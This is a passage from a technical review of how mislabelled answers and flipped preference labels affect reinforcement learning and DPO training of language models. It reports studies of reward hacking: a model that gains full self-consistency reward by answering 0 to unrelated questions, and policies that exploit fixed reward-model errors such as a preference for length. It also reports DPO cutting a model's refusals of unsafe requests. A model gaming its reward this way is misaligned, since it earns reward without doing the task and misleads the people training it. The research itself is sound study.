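With half the labels wrong, accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on questions with right and wrong labels. It later levelled off on the mislabelled questions while continuing to improve on the others. Yang and colleagues explain the early rise by shared weights, since learning to solve one problem also helps with similar ones. In their analysis, right answers win out in early training if the share of wrong labels is below

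$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning the right answer to one question helps with another. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, the limit is 50% when $\gamma$ is 1 and 75% when it is 3. A model that generalises well from correct examples can therefore tolerate more wrong labels.

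The analysis also suggests that the results at 100% noise are so poor because no correct labels remain to counteract the wrong ones. It assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, which is doubtful when the label is a mistake the model has already made.

### Why some models tolerate more wrong labels

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. To mislabel a question, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used its most frequent wrong answer as the label. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse when 50% or more were wrong.

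The wrong labels were the models' own mistakes, as in the experiment by Zhu and Kang, but the conditions were more favourable. At 70% noise, about 614 of the 2,048 questions still had correct labels. The researchers also kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it was capable of answering every question correctly. They used a fifth of Zhu and Kang's learning rate and added a small KL penalty.

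Rahman and colleagues link robustness to how quickly a model fits its training data. Trained on eight correctly labelled mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Llama also earned nearly the same training reward at every noise rate in mathematics, which suggests that it fitted the wrong labels as easily as the right ones. As judged by a language model, Llama's reasoning in mathematics supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

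To test whether training before reinforcement learning could change Llama's response to wrong labels, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. With 70% of the labels wrong, this model improved more than any other Llama they tried. SFT on the same reasoning without the extra mathematical text brought no meaningful improvement at that noise rate. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore seems to depend at least partly on what they learned before reinforcement learning.

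A model can also generate its labels as it trains. Rahman and colleagues used the model's most frequent answer to each question as the label. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as the final answer to unrelated questions. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then answered 0. All its answers agreed, so it received full reward. The model could still do the calculation, but scoring only its final answers would suggest that it had lost the skill.

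### Whether other skills fall below their starting level

Forgetting after training on noisy rewards has to be compared with forgetting after training on correct rewards, which varies widely. Luo and colleagues found that GRPO with correct rewards lowered scores on outside benchmarks, but Lai and colleagues and Cai and colleagues found no loss of general knowledge.

In another example from Rahman and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 4.3 points of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 questions from GPQA, after training on eight correctly labelled mathematics questions. It later regained at most 1.9 of those points. Its accuracy on three other science benchmarks rose by 2.0 to 4.8 points. A loss of a few points on one benchmark after noisy training therefore does not by itself show that the noise caused it.

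Yang and colleagues tested their models on three benchmarks outside mathematics: ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy in percent after ordinary GRPO training. The mathematics figure covers six benchmarks.

| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Outside, inactive | Mathematics, active | Outside, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 27.7 |
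| 10% | 44.5 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 54.7 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |

With 90% active noise, the model's average score on the three outside benchmarks was 1.9 points lower than before training. Scores fell on all three, but the drop on GPQA-Diamond amounted to three questions. At all other noise rates, the model did much better than before training. These results contain little evidence of forgetting if forgetting is defined strictly as scoring below the starting level.

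That test is too lenient here because the untrained model scored so poorly. It got 14.1% on GPQA-Diamond, well below chance, so it probably often failed to give an answer that could be scored. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 86.3% after training with 10% inactive noise. The 800 mathematics problems more likely taught the model to answer questions in the expected form than taught it that much school science, and a gain that large could hide a loss of knowledge.

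A comparison with a model trained on correct labels would avoid this problem, because both models would have learned the format. Yang and colleagues don't report one, and their lowest noise rate is 10%. With active noise, raising the rate from 10% to 50% lowered the average score outside mathematics by 7.7 points and the mathematics average by 2.7. Wrong labels reduced the benefit of training for other subjects, but this could reflect weaker learning rather than forgetting.

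With 50% wrong labels, mathematics scores under the two kinds of noise differed by only 0.6 points, but the average score outside mathematics was 8.1 points lower with active noise. With 70% wrong labels, the differences were 1.8 and 8.0 points. Rewarding wrong answers therefore lowered scores outside mathematics more than giving no reward did, even though performance on the training task was nearly equal. It is unclear whether the model lost knowledge or became worse at presenting its answers.

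Overconfidence may be part of the cause. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for overconfident predictions at 50% active noise, the average score outside mathematics rose by 7.1 points, to 56.2%, but the mathematics score rose by only 1.1 points. The penalty didn't correct any labels, so much of the damage outside mathematics may have come from a narrowing of the model's outputs rather than from the particular mistakes it learned.

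The paper's own method, Online Label Refinement, corrects labels. After five passes through the data, it replaces a label with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has become more common during training and was also the most frequent earlier. More than 90% of the replacements were correct. With 50% active noise, the method raised the mathematics average from 35.5% to 41.9% and the outside average from 49.1% to 53.9%.

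These gains depend heavily on the settings. The method replaces a label only if the answer's share has risen by more than a set threshold per pass, normally 0.05. With a threshold of 0.025, the mathematics average was only 35.4% and the outside average was 50.3%. With 0.075, they were 36.8% and 56.8%. Since small changes in the threshold can move the outside average by several points, a decline of 1.9 points at 90% noise is weak evidence of forgetting.

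Larger and different models gave similar results at 50% noise. Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on non-mathematical benchmarks rose well above its starting value with both kinds of noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 24.9% to 20.6% on ARC-Challenge with active noise but improved on the other two benchmarks, so its average rose slightly. Its ARC-Challenge score was again low enough that unscorable answers could explain the decline.

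These losses are all much smaller than those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in Cai and colleagues' experiment with noisy rewards. One likely reason is that their experiment started from an instruction-tuned model, which can already answer questions in the required form. Such a model has little to gain from learning the format, so any loss is easier to see. The type of noise and the training settings also differed.

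Rahman and colleagues trained the same Llama model as a baseline on mathematics questions, 70% of which had wrong labels. They report that its scores stayed flat or declined, including on a science benchmark outside the training subject. But they also report flat or declining scores after training it on eight correctly labeled questions, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong labels made the model forget more.

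## Mislabelled preferences and noisy reward models in language-model training

Many language models learn from comparisons between two answers rather than from answers marked right or wrong. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of such preference labels, whether people or language models did the labelling.

### What flipped labels do to DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on these comparisons. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it defines a margin

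$$u=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

The margin $u$ is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the policy's implied probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. This probability follows the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward. That reward works because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the change in probability determines the reward.

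Suppose careful labellers prefer one answer 90% of the time, since tastes differ. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers that share to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2$, or 74%. Liang, Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy under DPO also predicts 74%. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the best margin is $\ln(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the share of labels that favour an answer. The flips therefore lower this margin from 2.20 to 1.05.

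The next table extends this calculation. Its last two columns show how far, in nats, the best policy moves from a starting policy that gives both answers equally often. This distance is averaged over the best policy's answers.

| Flip rate | Labels favouring the better answer | Best margin | Distance, $\beta=1$ | Distance, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
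| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

With unlimited labels, noise therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, as it does with yes-or-no rewards. The size of the effect again depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, even a margin of 1.05 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 35,000, so the policy gives that answer almost every time with or without the flips.

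### One label per pair

The calculation assumes many labels for every pair of answers. In practice, a dataset often has only one or a few labels per pair, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They consider a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each answer separately. In that case, minimising the DPO loss pushes every margin towards infinity. The value of $\beta$ affects how quickly the margins grow but not their limit.

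When a pair has only one label, the winner is preferred 100% of the time, so the policy can fit the label perfectly only by making $\sigma(u)$ equal to 1. The strength of each update, $1-\sigma(u)$, shrinks from 0.5 at a margin $u$ of 0 to 0.10 at 2.20 and 0.007 at 5, but it never reaches zero. The same updates apply to a flipped label, where they widen the margin in the wrong direction.

Under these conditions, noise can even move the policy further from its starting point. Suppose the starting policy chooses the better of two answers 80% of the time. Fully fitting a correct label moves it by $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats, while fully fitting a flipped label moves it by $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the average distance is 0.50 nats, more than twice the distance with correct labels. If distance from the starting policy predicts forgetting, noise should increase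 forgetting, the opposite of the prediction for unlimited labels.

Real training probably falls between these extremes. Pairs share network weights, so correct labels on similar pairs can counteract a wrong one, and developers usually stop training long before the margins become enormous. Fisch and colleagues still consider their simplified case more realistic than it looks, because a language model has far more parameters than the dataset has labels.

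Liang, Chen and colleagues add that DPO makes its largest updates on pairs where the policy favours the answer labelled worse. If the policy favours the correct answer by a margin of 2.20, a flipped label produces an update of strength 0.90, nine times that of a correct label. This imbalance is useful when each pair has many labels, because a few flipped labels can stop the correct ones from widening the margin indefinitely. But if a pair's only label is wrong, no correct label for that pair counteracts it.

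The ROPO method weakens updates on disputed preference pairs and discards the pairs with the largest losses. Flipping 40% of the labels reportedly lowered its win rate by at most 4%. Filtering by the ordinary DPO loss would be less reliable. If labellers would split 60 to 40 and 30% of their labels are then flipped, a mislabelled pair is guaranteed to have a higher loss than a correctly labelled one only when the policy's predictions are already within 4 percentage points of their final values.

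### When preferred answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer drops from 30% to 1% and the rejected one from 20% to 0.001%. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.42, although the policy gives some other answer 99% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that policies that minimise the loss in their simplified case can put nearly all their probability on answers that never appear in the training data.

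In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs that each used a different prompt. Much of the probability moved to versions of "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

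Their explanation concerns how a language model represents words. The model scores each possible next word by comparing the word's vector with a vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

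A simplified example places responses on a single scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, which is in the direction of agreement. One step in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, "No" by −0.5 and "Never" by −0.75. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which matches the label, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

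The same effect can remove behaviour that a model already had. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. This is direct evidence of forgetting, but Razin and colleagues attribute the forgetting to similar answers, not wrong labels.

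None of the experiments described here shows that label noise increases displacement. In the one-scale example, flipping the label reverses the step, so "Never" and "No" gain and "Yes" loses. Random flips would therefore weaken the average push towards "Yes". But people probably make most labelling mistakes on pairs of similar answers, which are also the pairs most prone to displacement. Noise and displacement could then occur together in a dataset without one causing the other.

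### Losses that correct for flips

If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, a loss can cancel its average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, combine the loss for the label as given, $L$, with the loss for the reversed label, $L'$:

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Dividing restores the signal that the flips shrank but magnifies random variation, as in the backward correction for yes-or-no rewards. The divisor is $1-2\varepsilon$ because both error rates equal $\varepsilon$. The weights on $L$ and $L'$ are 1.33 and −0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, 3 and −2 at 40%, and 5.5 and −4.5 at 45%.

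Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's error that is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which labels are flipped, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the bound at its noise-free level would therefore take about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes a simplified type of policy and starting answers that cover the relevant behaviour well.

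Correcting the average doesn't stop the policy from overfitting individual labels. An older alternative, conservative DPO, adds the two losses with weights of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ instead of subtracting one from the other. The table compares the strength of each method's update at three margins, calculated from their formulas at a 20% flip rate. A positive value means the update widens the margin in favour of the labelled winner.

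| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 1.39 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.30 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Conservative DPO stops widening the margin at 1.39, where the policy gives the labelled winner an 80% chance, and pulls larger margins back. The noise-corrected loss always pushes the margin wider with a strength of at least 0.33, so with one label per pair it would keep widening the margin much faster than ordinary DPO. This suggests that a loss that is correct on average could move the policy further from its starting point than the loss it corrects.

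Chowdhury and colleagues still found that the corrected loss performed better than DPO and conservative DPO on film-review and dialogue tasks with flipped labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that conservative DPO also did poorly when most labels expressed only moderate confidence, because it matches the labellers' probabilities accurately without necessarily making the best answer the most likely one. None of these results shows which loss causes the least forgetting.

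Fisch and colleagues use a different method to stop margins from growing without limit. They first train a reward model, then train the policy so that its margins match the differences between the reward model's scores, which are finite. This method performed about as well as DPO with unbiased preference data and significantly better with biased data, particularly when they guarded against the worst case among several plausible reward models.

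More recent methods try to identify unreliable labels or limit their influence. Qu and colleagues learn a weight for each pair by checking whether the policy's preference stays the same after translating the prompt into Chinese and back. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers that the policies agree on. Each flipped label is used to train only one policy, so the others could outweigh its effect.

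### Flipped labels over repeated rounds

Developers sometimes run DPO in several rounds, each using new answers from the latest policy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how flipped labels affect this process. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to give helpful answers by SFT, then ran three rounds of DPO with $\beta=0.1$. After each round, the policy generated new answers, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue flipped a set share of the resulting labels.

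A language model then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the SFT model. A win rate of 50% means the two did equally well.

| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

At flip rates of 10% and 30%, the policy lost some of its gains in the third round but stayed better than the SFT model. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it ended one point below its starting level, a difference small enough to be chance. Helpfulness fell clearly below its starting level only when most labels were wrong. Randomly flipping a minority of labels therefore removed much of the benefit of training but left the model's original helpfulness intact.

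Fu and Xue attribute the late decline to the reference policy. Each round measures the margin relative to the previous round's policy, so errors from one round become the starting point for the next. A KL penalty towards the latest policy also does little to stop a gradual drift away from the original. When Fu and Xue instead used a weighted average of all policies so far as the reference, the third-round win rate at 30% flips rose from 53.2% to 58.9%. At 70% flips it rose from 42.8% to 46.4%, still below the starting level.

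They also tested prompts from a different dataset, but report those results only with 10% of labels flipped. The win rate there fell from 57.4% in the second round to 51.1% in the third, a larger drop than on the training dataset. This suggests that benefits on unfamiliar prompts may disappear first, but there was no matching run with correct labels, so the result doesn't show that noise caused the drop.

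None of the preference experiments described here both flipped labels and tested general skills, such as knowledge, mathematics or coding, before and after training. Fu and Xue measured helpfulness, and the tests of the noise-corrected loss, ROPO and the translation-based weights measured how well policies learned summarisation, dialogue or similar tasks. It is therefore unknown whether mislabelled preferences cause the kind of damage that noisy rewards did to Cai and colleagues' Llama model. A first test would need little new training because it could reuse the 15 policies that Fu and Xue trained with ordinary DPO across five flip rates.

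### Errors in a learned reward model

Training a separate reward model on the preference labels turns random errors into consistent ones. A label may be flipped by chance, but once the reward model has learned the error and its weights are fixed, it gives the same answer the same mistaken score every time.

Suppose a policy gives 100 equally good answers equally often. If the reward model added a fresh random error each time it scored an answer, every answer would have the same average reward and the average update would be zero. If each answer instead had a fixed error, one answer would score highest, typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Training without a KL penalty would eventually make the policy give only that answer. Its KL divergence from the original policy would then be $\ln(100)$, or about 4.6 nats, even though its answers would be no better.

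More preference labels would reduce errors of this kind, because the flips would average out during reward-model training, but would not remove a bias that labellers share. For example, many preference datasets favour longer answers, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and the policy learns to write more. Averaging several reward models would not remove a shared bias either, since models trained on the same biased labels tend to make the same error.

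*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) studied how a policy exploits such errors over long training. Its preference model compares answers on three scales instead of giving a single score, which roughly correspond to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Training standardises the results on each scale before adding them up, so an answer that scores +2 on one scale and −1.2 on each of the other two totals −0.4 and becomes less likely.

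Exploitation can still develop if the differences between answers concentrate on one scale. The researchers therefore added a controller that detects this change, reduces the weight of the dominant scale and strengthens the KL penalty. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using preference models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without the controller. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, after each epoch (one pass through the prompts).

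| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2B | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8B | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8B | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Umer and colleagues describe the policy trained with the 2B model as declining from epoch 2, and the one trained with the 8B model as declining at epoch 3. They suggest that the smaller model is noisier and so easier to exploit. The scores only weakly support this. Without the controller, both policies peaked at epoch 2, and the one trained with the 8B model had lost more by epoch 3 (3.1 points, compared with 1.5). By epoch 5, the losses were 8.1 points with the 8B model and 9.4 with the 2B model.

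The decline looks more like exploitation of a consistent error than random drift. At epoch 3, in the runs without the controller, the differences between answers had become more concentrated on one scale, and the answers were about 9% to 10% longer than in the runs with it. Correcting the imbalance kept performance close to its peak, which would be surprising if the updates were drifting at random.

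Even the lowest score, 39.3%, was well above the starting model's win rate of about 22.6%. The policies lost improvements made earlier in fine-tuning, but there is no sign that they became worse at following instructions than the starting model. The researchers didn't vary label noise, and their two preference models were built on different language models, so noise is only one possible reason for the difference between them. Training preference models of the same size on labels with different flip rates would show whether noisier labels make exploitation start earlier.
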